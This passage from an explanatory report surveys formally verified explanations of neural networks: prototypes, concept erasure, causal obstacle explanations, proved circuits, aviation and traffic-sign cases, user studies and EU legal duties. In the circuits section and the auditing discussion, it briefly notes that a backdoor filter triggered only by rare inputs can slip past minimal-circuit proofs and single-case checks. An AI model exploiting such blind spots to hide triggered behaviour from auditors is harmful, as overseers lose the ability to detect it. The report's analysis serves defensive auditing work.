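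| Images | Top-ranked prototypes needed | Pairs needed, correct decisions | Pairs needed, wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 8.8 | 6.2 | none sampled |
| small colour photographs, 10 classes | 41.4 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| cars | 24.9 | 992 | 31,634 |
| cats and dogs | 77.7 | 749 | 18,130 |
| birds | 239.3 | 671 | 98,000 |

For wrong decisions about birds, the explanation contained all 98,000 pairs of a prototype and a position (2,000 prototypes and 49 positions), so it only restated that the full representation determines the decision. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the usual ten-prototype explanations are misleading. The averages don't quite establish this, because correct decisions about cars needed 12.3 top-ranked prototypes on average, and ten may have been enough for many of them. The method also allows every combination of similarities within the limits,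 even if no image could produce it, so fewer prototypes might be enough for real images.

The guarantee applies to every possible image that meets the stated condition, with no epsilon bound. But the condition fixes exact similarity values, and another photograph will almost never have a royal-beak similarity of exactly 8.

Soria and colleagues added labels such as "royal beak" to make the example readable, but the labels are not part of the proof. They acknowledge that prototypes have no direct link to human concepts. For each prototype, the network stores only a vector from a training photograph. Someone who looks at the corresponding patch may see a beak, while the vector may respond to an orange area of a certain size, and the proof would be equally valid in both cases.

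### Concepts that a program can erase

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, start from the names of concepts instead. They use CLIP, a model trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. To get a vector for "taxi", they average CLIP's vectors for captions such as "a photo of a taxi". A linear map translates between CLIP's vectors and those of the image classifier they want to explain. Their program can then erase a concept from the classifier's internal vector for an image and check whether the prediction changes.

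The features are 150 to 300 such concepts, each either present or erased. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts such that the prediction stays the same if the program keeps them, no matter which others it erases. With 300 concepts, the domain has up to 2³⁰⁰ members, each an altered internal vector rather than an image.

Nobody can check that many combinations, so Canizales and colleagues check only one, in which they erase every concept outside the explanation. This would be enough if restoring an erased concept never changed a correct match back into a mismatch, a property they call monotonicity. They tested this property on the most common explanations by restoring ten random concepts one after another. The prediction held in 52.5% to 99.1% of the tests, depending on the model and the type of image. The lowest figure came from satellite images of rivers that the model had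 mistaken for farmland.

They present these rates as probabilistic support for the method. But a sufficient set must preserve the prediction whichever other concepts are present, so every failed test is a counterexample to an explanation that the program reported as sufficient. Nearly half the tests for the rivers produced such a counterexample.

Their contrastive explanations are more reliable. If erasing a set of concepts changes the prediction, the program has detected the change directly. If a set can change the prediction but erasing all of it does not, then erasing some part of it must, so the set is not minimal. One check per set is therefore enough to apply the definition, even without monotonicity. Canizales and colleagues also say that failures of monotonicity do not affect the correctness of their algorithms for contrastive explanations, but this is too strong for the algorithm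 that shrinks large sets by removing one concept at a time. Like the deletion algorithm in the two-pixel example, it can stop at a set that contains a much smaller set that also changes the prediction.

What "erase" means is a further choice, and the paper compares three methods:

- Ortho, which the paper introduces, sets the strength of the erased concept to zero, keeps the strengths of all the others and otherwise changes the vector as little as possible.
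- SpLiCE rewrites the vector as a mixture of a few concept vectors and leaves out the erased one.
- LEACE learns from data how to alter vectors so that no linear classifier can detect the concept.

The methods can disagree because concepts overlap. Suppose the vector for "taxi" is (1, 0), the vector for "wheel" is (0.6, 0.8), and the image has the vector (1, 0.5). The model predicts "car" if the two coordinates add up to at least 1, and here they add up to 1.5. Ortho erases "taxi" by setting the first coordinate to 0 while keeping the strength of "wheel" at 1, which gives (0, 1.25). The sum is 1.25, so the prediction is still "car". A mixture method writes the image as 0.625 times "taxi" plus 0.625 times "wheel". Leaving out "taxi" gives (0.375, 0.5), with a sum of 0.875, so the prediction changes. For the same model and image, "taxi" is therefore a contrastive explanation under the mixture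 method but not under Ortho.

The experiments show similar disagreements. For correctly recognised cars, the most common explanations with Ortho were the presence of "taxi" and a negative value for "flight". With LEACE they were the presence of "civic", and the presence of "wheel" together with a negative value for "barrier". Canizales and colleagues call all of these abductive, but their own counts list no abductive explanations from LEACE, so the LEACE pair may be contrastive. SpLiCE caused a more basic problem, because rewriting a vector as a mixture changes it slightly even when nothing is erased. For one type of network, this alone often changed the prediction. The domain meant to explain the original decision then did not contain that decision, and they dropped SpLiCE for those networks.

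The results can still suggest to an overseer why a model makes a particular mistake. Erasing "civic" corrected 75% of one model's misclassified trucks, erasing "van" corrected 65%, and erasing "taxi" corrected 55%. In most of the groups studied, ten or fewer explanations covered all the images.

Other results give reason to doubt the concept names. The most common explanations for satellite images of farmland included "fairy" and "coal", and one for ordinary photographs of ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". Canizales and colleagues treat such cases as evidence that a model relies on irrelevant concepts. That may be so, or the vector for "sausage" may simply point in a direction that photographs of ships happen to share. In their own check of the linear maps, they used images chosen because they showed wings and no horns, but a separately trained measure of concept strength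 gave horns 0.76 and wings 0.11 with CLIP. Either the labels in the published table are swapped, or the measure does not detect the concepts it is named for.

### Obstacles on a track

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) explains why a simulated car with a neural controller crashes on a track with obstacles. Each obstacle is a feature that is either present or absent, and no second model is needed to define it. The program determines the outcome by rerunning the simulation.

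They distinguish two purposes for an explanation. To reproduce a crash, a developer needs a sufficient explanation, a minimal set of obstacles that causes the same crash when the program removes all the others. To prevent it, a developer needs a necessary explanation, a minimal set whose removal from the original scene changes the outcome. In their example with six obstacles, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are sufficient. Removing obstacle 3 alone does not prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 are also sufficient, but removing 1 and 3 together does.

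A necessary explanation is a contrastive explanation over all the scenes that removing obstacles can produce, for the same reason as with erased concepts. A sufficient explanation in this sense is weaker than a sufficient set because it covers only the scene in which every other obstacle is gone. If obstacle 2 came back, the car might swerve early and miss the place where it crashed. To show that three obstacles out of 19 cause the crash whichever others are present, a program would have to simulate 65,536 scenes. This limit on what a sufficient explanation covers is also why Yaacov and colleagues can say that neither type of explanation follows from the other, although abductive and contrastive explanations over a shared domain determine each other.

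The search for a necessary explanation begins with 50 random removals, which the program uses to rank the obstacles by their apparent influence. It then removes obstacles in that order until the outcome changes, and looks for a smaller set among those it removed. Yaacov and colleagues tested this search on two driving simulators and 15 types of track, with 15 to 19 obstacles. They did not let the program remove the obstacle that the car had hit, since that answer would be trivial. In every setting, the ranked search needed fewer simulations than trying all sets in order of size. The savings ranged from large (76 simulations instead of 301) to slight (324 instead of 340).

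They also used the explanations to repair scenes by moving only the obstacles listed in an explanation. On a short, narrow, winding track with 19 obstacles, the repaired scenes differed from the originals by 0.42 on average, compared with 1.03 for random changes and 0.67 for an earlier method that learns from past simulations.

The program counts a crash as prevented if the car no longer fails in the same way, even if it hits a different obstacle. An overseer should therefore check how the new run ends. The results also hold only for obstacles at their exact positions in a simulator without random variation, so no proof covers an obstacle ten centimetres to the left. The unproved link in this case is between the simulator and the road, and engineers can test it by staging the scene.

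### Components of the network

The last unit is the network's own machinery. A circuit is a part of a network that reproduces the behaviour of the whole on some task. Researchers usually look for circuits by switching off components and checking on a sample of inputs that the output barely changes. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a proof. Let *G* be the full network, *C* the circuit and α the values that replace the outputs of all other components. The circuit has to satisfy

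$$\forall z \in Z:\quad \|f_C(z \mid \alpha) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta,$$

where *Z* is a set of epsilon-balls around chosen inputs and δ is the permitted difference in the output scores. The verifier receives two copies of the network joined at the input, one complete and one reduced to the circuit, and bounds the difference between them.

A circuit fixes parts of the model, whereas an abductive explanation fixes parts of the input. The circuit's guarantee also limits how much its scores can differ from the network's, rather than directly guaranteeing the same decision. If no score differs by more than δ, the circuit and the network make the same decision wherever the winning class leads by more than 2δ.

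The following table compares circuits that passed a test on sampled inputs with circuits that passed the proof. In both, components outside the circuit output zero. The components are single units for digits. For the rest, they are filters, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern across an image.

| Images | Components, sampled | Sampled circuits that hold over the whole range | Components, proved | Average time for proof |
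|---|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| small colour photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits hold over the whole range by construction, and on average they have only one to three extra components. Finding a sampled circuit took less than a second.

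Setting the other components to zero is an arbitrary choice, much like filling in missing pixels with black. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, in which the chosen inputs stay fixed and the other components' outputs can take any values that inputs in a given range would produce. Circuits found by setting the other components to zero met this guarantee in 38% to 58% of cases, and circuits found by setting them to average values met it in 33% to 63%. The proved circuits were again about the same size as the others. A single query can check both guarantees.

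Adding a component to a circuit can make it worse, as fixing a pixel did in the lighting example. Suppose a network has three units. The first copies input 2, and the other two copy input 1. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of units are 1. The two copies of input 1 cancel out, so the network always outputs input 2, and the first unit alone is a perfect circuit. But a program that tries removing one unit at a time keeps all three, because removing one copy of input 1 leaves the other with nothing to cancel it.

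Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if three conditions hold: the circuit meets both guarantees, the range for replaced outputs includes the range for inputs, and any mixture of internal values from two inputs could also come from a single input. The last condition is hard to meet because later layers compute their values from earlier ones, so an early layer's response to one image combined with a later layer's response to another often matches no image.

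The result is a diagram of numbered filters, but somebody still has to find out what each one detects. The proof also covers only the chosen range. A filter that responds only to a hidden trigger does not activate on small variations of ordinary images, so replacing its output with zero has no effect on those images, and a minimal circuit leaves the filter out.

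## Applications, studies of people and legal duties: what overseers need to know

An overseer makes decisions about weather, road signs or loan applicants, but a verifier's proof is about pixels, table columns or vectors. It is easy to make mistakes when moving from one to the other, even in careful work on real systems.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

Wu and colleagues applied VeriX to a network that helps steer an aircraft on the ground. A camera on the right wing photographs the taxiway, software crops the picture and reduces it to 27 by 54 grey pixels, and the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline. A controller then corrects the aircraft's position. In the six examples they published, each estimate was within 0.20 metres of the true distance.

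The network produces a number instead of a decision, so the guarantee needs a tolerance δ. While the pixels in the explanation stay fixed, no permitted change to the others can move the estimate by more than δ. Wu and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 5% of the brightness scale. The explanations mostly followed the painted lines but also included an area at the bottom middle of the picture, which the network apparently uses to detect whether there is a centreline.

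Wu and colleagues' proof holds the pixels in the explanation at their exact values. A passing cloud darkens those pixels along with all the others, so the proof does not cover even a slight uniform change of brightness. It therefore does not support their conclusion that modest changes, such as a change of brightness due to the weather, will not compromise taxiing.

The explanations are some evidence against the conclusion. If no 5% change could move the estimate by more than δ, a complete verifier with enough time would have returned an empty explanation. Unless every fixed pixel was fixed only because its check reached the 300-second limit, some change within the range moves the estimate by more than δ, although that change may look nothing like weather.

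The size of an explanation also doesn't show how much weather affects a network. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, δ is 0.1 metres, and a network with two pixels estimates the distance as 10(*p*₁ − *p*₂) metres. Changing either pixel by 0.05 moves the estimate by 0.5 metres, which is more than δ, so the explanation contains both. Uniform brightening has no effect because the two changes cancel out. A second network estimates the distance as 10*p*₁ metres. Its explanation is shorter, containing only the first pixel, but the network fails under uniform brightening of 0.05, which moves its estimate by 0.5 metres.

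To test for changes in brightness, engineers could hold no pixels fixed and check that the estimate stays within δ of the original when the whole picture brightens or darkens by any amount up to a limit τ. They could choose τ by filming the same taxiway in different weather. Rain, glare and shadows would need separate checks because they change some parts of the picture more than others. Each result would apply to only one picture, and it would limit the change in the network's estimate, not its total error. If the original estimate was already wrong by 0.20 metres, the error could reach 0.20 + δ metres.

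### One dangerous confusion

Some errors matter much more than others. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a "no passing" sign may do little harm, but one that mistakes it for a 60 km/h limit may drive through a junction. ViTaX, the system presented in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026), lets the user name the dangerous alternative and checks only that one.

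Suppose that, for some range of changes, the verifier computes these bounds on a network's scores:

| Class | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| stop | 6 | 8 |
| no passing | 5 | 7 |
| 60 km/h | 2 | 4 |

The ordinary check fails because "no passing" might reach 7 while "stop" falls to 6. VeriX would then have to hold more pixels fixed to rule out a fairly harmless confusion. The targeted check succeeds because the lowest score for "stop" is above the highest score for "60 km/h".

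An untargeted explanation does offer some insight into the dangerous case, although Wang and colleagues argue that it offers none. If VeriX proves that no other class can replace "stop" while certain pixels are fixed, then "60 km/h" cannot replace it either. The drawback is that the explanation may fix more pixels than are needed to rule out "60 km/h" alone.

ViTaX also reverses the usual meaning of the list of pixels: the listed pixels are free to vary, whereas those in an abductive explanation are fixed. It ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the dangerous class's score, then looks for the largest group from the top of this ranking that can vary by epsilon without that class overtaking the original. All other pixels keep their exact values. In an example with 16 features, the verifier rejects the top 16 and the top 8, accepts the top 4, rejects the top 6 and accepts the top 5,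 so ViTaX lists the first five.

An overseer who has used one system could misread the other. An empty VeriX explanation means that no change within the range alters the decision, whereas an empty ViTaX explanation means that the verifier could not prove the decision safe even when only the most sensitive pixel varied. As epsilon grows, VeriX's smallest possible list can only grow and ViTaX's can only shrink.

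The reversal also affects the published comparison, which treats a shorter list as better for both systems. For handwritten digits, ViTaX listed 121 of 784 pixels on average and VeriX listed 472. But ViTaX's guarantee lets only the 121 listed pixels vary, while VeriX's lets the 312 it didn't list vary and rules out every wrong class. Neither guarantee includes the other, because ViTaX starts with the most sensitive pixels and VeriX with the least sensitive, so different pixels are free to vary. ViTaX is faster, taking 12 seconds per digit compared with 700 for VeriX.

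For traffic signs, ViTaX listed about 31 pixels. Its guarantee would not cover dirt, fading or a shadow across the sign, because these would change pixels outside the list. An overseer would want a proof that the classifier cannot output "60 km/h" even when every pixel varies. When ViTaX can prove this, it lists all the pixels, so a longer list means a broader guarantee.

The condition that Wang and colleagues check shows only that the dangerous class cannot outscore the original one, although they describe it as guaranteeing that the original classification persists. Another class, such as "no passing" in the table above, might still be the model's prediction. They acknowledge among the limitations that the guarantee may not extend to other classes. For a loan model with only two outcomes, the targeted and untargeted checks are the same.

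They report no tests with people and write that studies with domain experts are still needed to find out whether the explanations help anyone check a model.

### Studies of people who receive sufficient features

The evidence about people comes mainly from studies of Anchors, which uses sampling rather than proof to identify sufficient features. In 2018 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented Anchors, asked people to predict a model's behaviour. According to the review *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024), participants predicted more accurately and confidently with Anchors than with LIME, across several kinds of data and model.

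Two years later, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal found the opposite for tabular data. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) compare those results with their own experiments on two other tasks. For each task they recruited 80 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and assigned 20 to each type of explanation. Participants answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions without it. The first row of the table gives Hase and Bansal's results. GAM is a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

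| Question for participants | No explanation | LIME | SHAP | GAM | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What will the model decide? | 70.7% | 81.9% | not tested | not tested | 75.8% |
| Will the output rise if this feature rises? | 48.6% | 69.4% | 41.4% | 45.7% | not tested |
| Did the training data contain a certain error? | 40.7% | 48.0% | 67.4% | 64.4% | not tested |

Anchors' advantage over no explanation is about five percentage points, but each figure has a margin of error of seven to nine points, so this experiment does not establish that Anchors helped. The other two rows show that the best explanation depends on the question. LIME was the only one that helped people predict the effect of raising a feature, but it was little use for finding the error in the data, where somebody had replaced missing values with the average.

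Chen and colleagues also trained a program to answer the same questions from the same information. After training on 1,000 cases, it predicted the model's decision correctly 88.7% of the time without an explanation, 93.7% with Anchors and 100% with LIME. Anchors' explanations therefore did contain useful information, but less than LIME's. One likely reason is that a sufficient set supports a prediction only for cases that match it, so the reader has to guess about the rest.

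Two studies from 2025 used loan decisions. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), twelve participants praised rule-based explanations as useful and easy to understand, and twelve complained that the rules came without reasoning. An abductive explanation could draw the same complaint, because it guarantees the outcome without showing how the model reaches it. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the decision, made the interface harder to understand overall.

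*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) ran six surveys on the same seven loan scenarios. Each survey used a different display, including one from Anchors. The models were biased, and people trusted them less when they understood them better. Lower trust is the right response to a biased model, so a company that chose explanations by how much trust they produced could end up with the least informative ones.

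### No direct comparison of perturbation models

No published study appears to give people explanations of the same decision under different perturbation models and measure what they learn. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) comes nearest, though it tested altered inputs and not sufficient sets. Participants played a game called Alien Zoo, in which they chose plants to feed to imaginary animals and received advice on what would have worked better. One group saw the closest successful alternative, whether or not it was plausible, while the other saw only plausible alternatives, meaning ones that resembled the data.

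The group shown the closest alternatives performed better than the group shown realistic ones. But it was no better at naming the plants that mattered, and the two groups had almost the same opinion of the explanations. Realistic alternatives may be less helpful because they tend to change several things at once, as contrastive explanations do when rules exclude impossible inputs. The players had no knowledge of the animals to help them recognise a plausible alternative, so the result may not carry over to a loan officer, who knows what applicants are like.

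*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared single altered values with ranges of values, a choice similar to the one between ordinary and inflated explanations. Participants estimated a number with a model's help. The experiment did not confirm the benefit earlier work had found for single altered values.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by showing everyone the same model and input, giving each group an explanation from a different domain, and asking for predictions on new inputs both inside and outside that domain. The most useful result would be how often people wrongly apply a guarantee to inputs outside its domain. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026), a study of shortened logical explanations, separately measures accuracy on new cases, answer time and confidence, and these measures would suit this test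 too.

### Satisfaction and performance

Measuring performance separately matters because people's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to what they learned from it. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested this with chess puzzles. When participants made a mistake in the practice puzzles, an AI assistant recommended the best move. One group received an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A second group received an explanation of the tactic, for example that the move forked the king and rook. A third group received no explanation. Everyone then solved test puzzles without help.

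People scored higher if they used fewer moves and less time. On the test puzzles, scores averaged 0.129 with useful explanations, 0.102 with empty ones and 0.110 with none. Scores with useful explanations were statistically significantly higher than with empty ones, but not than with none. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, and people who received useful explanations did not rate them as more informative.

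Shymanski and colleagues excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes, which may have removed some of the people who learned least. With about 30 answers per group, the survey could also have missed a real difference in satisfaction.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of explanation. In the study, 28 people predicted how the language model GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanation of an earlier answer and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

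For verified explanations the risk may be greater, since the word "proved" invites confidence whatever the perturbation domain.

### What the law requires in the European Union

Three articles of the EU's AI Act are relevant to explanations of high-risk systems, which include those that assess a person's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires providers to make such a system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must describe the system's accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, features that help explain its output.

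Article 14 requires the system's design to enable overseers to understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. An explanation that raises confidence without improving accuracy works against this last aim.

Article 86 lets people ask the deployer of a high-risk system to explain a decision based on it if they consider that the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unsigned guide for deployers, the right applies even if a person makes the final decision.

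The EU changed the dates in July 2026 by adopting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Under the amended *Article 113*, the sections that contain Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, which suggests that it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed, so a deployer could argue that nobody can use the Article 86 right until December 2027.

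People can already rely on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, when a decision is fully automated. In Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract of about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

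The Court added that it might be enough to tell a person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a contrastive explanation, but the ruling does not define which differences count. For example, a bank's model might refuse a renter who has a clean repayment record and earns 1,500 euros. A higher salary would have led to approval if salary can take any value, but no change in salary would have if it can differ by only 100 euros. Both statements are true, and an applicant who received only the second might wrongly conclude that salary did not matter.

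None of these rules requires a formal proof or mentions perturbation domains, but technical standards still could. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the postponement gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply. A standard could require every explanation to state the inputs it covers.

### Matching the question to the domain

Overseers and applicants ask different questions, and each question calls for a different set of inputs.

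| Question | Inputs to check | What to compute | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could sensor noise change this decision? | all readings within their measured errors | a proof with no feature fixed | larger faults, and the reasons for the decision |
| Does the model read this attribute? | the full feature space | two inputs that differ only in the attribute but get different decisions | features that stand in for the attribute |
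| What settled cases like ours? | past cases, or a distribution learned from them | a probabilistic explanation | small groups for which it may always fail |
| Could a rare input trigger something else? | every input the software accepts | the verifier's counterexamples | triggers that work only for other cases |
| What could the applicant change? | inputs this applicant could bring about | contrastive explanations | the cost of the change, and later changes to the model |

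**Sensor noise.** Noise affects every reading at once, including those an explanation would hold fixed, so the overseer needs a proof of robustness instead of a list of features. If the proof fails, the same calculation can show which sensor to improve. In the three-feature example with a margin of 2, an error of 0.4 in every reading can reduce the margin by 2.4, because the first feature counts four times as much as each of the others. Halving the first sensor's error lowers this to 1.6, which is safe. Eliminating the second sensor's error would lower it only to 2, which is the entire margin.

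**A particular attribute.** The explanations of one decision cannot show that a model ignores an attribute. Home ownership appears in no explanation for the renter whose loan the bank approved, because owning a home would not have changed the approval, yet the model does use it. To settle the question for every applicant, the verifier can compare two copies of the model and search for inputs *x* and *x′* such that

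$$x_j = x'_j \ \text{for every } j \ne i \quad\text{and}\quad \kappa(x) \ne \kappa(x').$$

If a verifier proves that no two inputs differing only in attribute *i* receive different decisions, then *i* never affects a decision by itself. The search has to include unrealistic pairs, because constraint-aware explanations, which consider only realistic inputs, can name features that the model does not use and miss ones that it does. Even a proof about sex would not rule out discrimination through a form of address, such as "Ms".

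A probabilistic explanation shows what usually determines a decision, and the inflated explanations of Izza and colleagues show which other cases a proof covers. An overseer should still count how many past cases fall within all the ranges of an inflated explanation, because it can cover an enormous number of possible inputs but hardly any real cases.

Searching for hidden triggers over all possible inputs works better for tables than for images. An auditor who generated a counterexample for each pixel in one of the 2018 digit explanations would have about 500 images to inspect, most of them probably noise. Checking one applicant's case cannot rule out a trigger that works only for other applicants. If the auditor already suspects a particular field, searching with two copies of the model is better because it covers every applicant.

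**Changes open to the applicant.** An epsilon-ball is a poor model of what people can do, since a person can get older but not younger, and may find it easier to pay off a debt than to double a salary. For the refused renter on 1,500 euros, the contrastive explanations over the full feature space are a higher salary and owning a home. If the applicant cannot buy a home and could earn at most 300 euros more within a year, there is no contrastive explanation, because no change within reach would lead to approval. In the model with a hidden branch code, a refused applicant given explanations over the full feature space would learn that a different code leads to approval. An auditor needs this information, but the bank should not send it to applicants.

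### Reporting several domains together

Overseers can't answer all five questions using a single domain, which is the main reason to report several. Differences between the explanations can also show an auditor where to look for an unusual rule or a hidden trigger, for example when a branch code is part of the explanation over the full feature space but not over recorded applications.

A report that covers several domains has to state that their guarantees do not combine, any more than the colours on VeriX's pixel map do. For example, the bank's model approves a loan for a home owner who earns 2,500 euros and has never missed a repayment. It would still approve the loan if the applicant rented instead, or if they had missed a repayment, but not if both were true. Someone who read the first two results might easily assume that the approval would also hold if both changed.

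Longer reports also take more effort to read. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), 130 people in two groups read explanations of why an automated scheduler had put two meetings at particular times. Each group read a different pair of explanations, and both groups clearly preferred the shorter one. The chess experiment suggests that preferring an explanation is not the same as understanding it, but an overseer with hundreds of decisions to check is unlikely to read five explanations for each.

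A reasonable compromise is to give each reader the answer to one question, in a sentence that names the inputs it covers, and to keep the other answers on file for auditors. A loan applicant might read, "With a salary of 2,000 euros and no other changes, we would have approved this loan." A pilot or engineer might read, "If the whole picture becomes up to 5% brighter or darker, this estimate moves by at most 10 centimetres." Each sentence states the change and its limits, so the reader does not need to know what a perturbation domain is.
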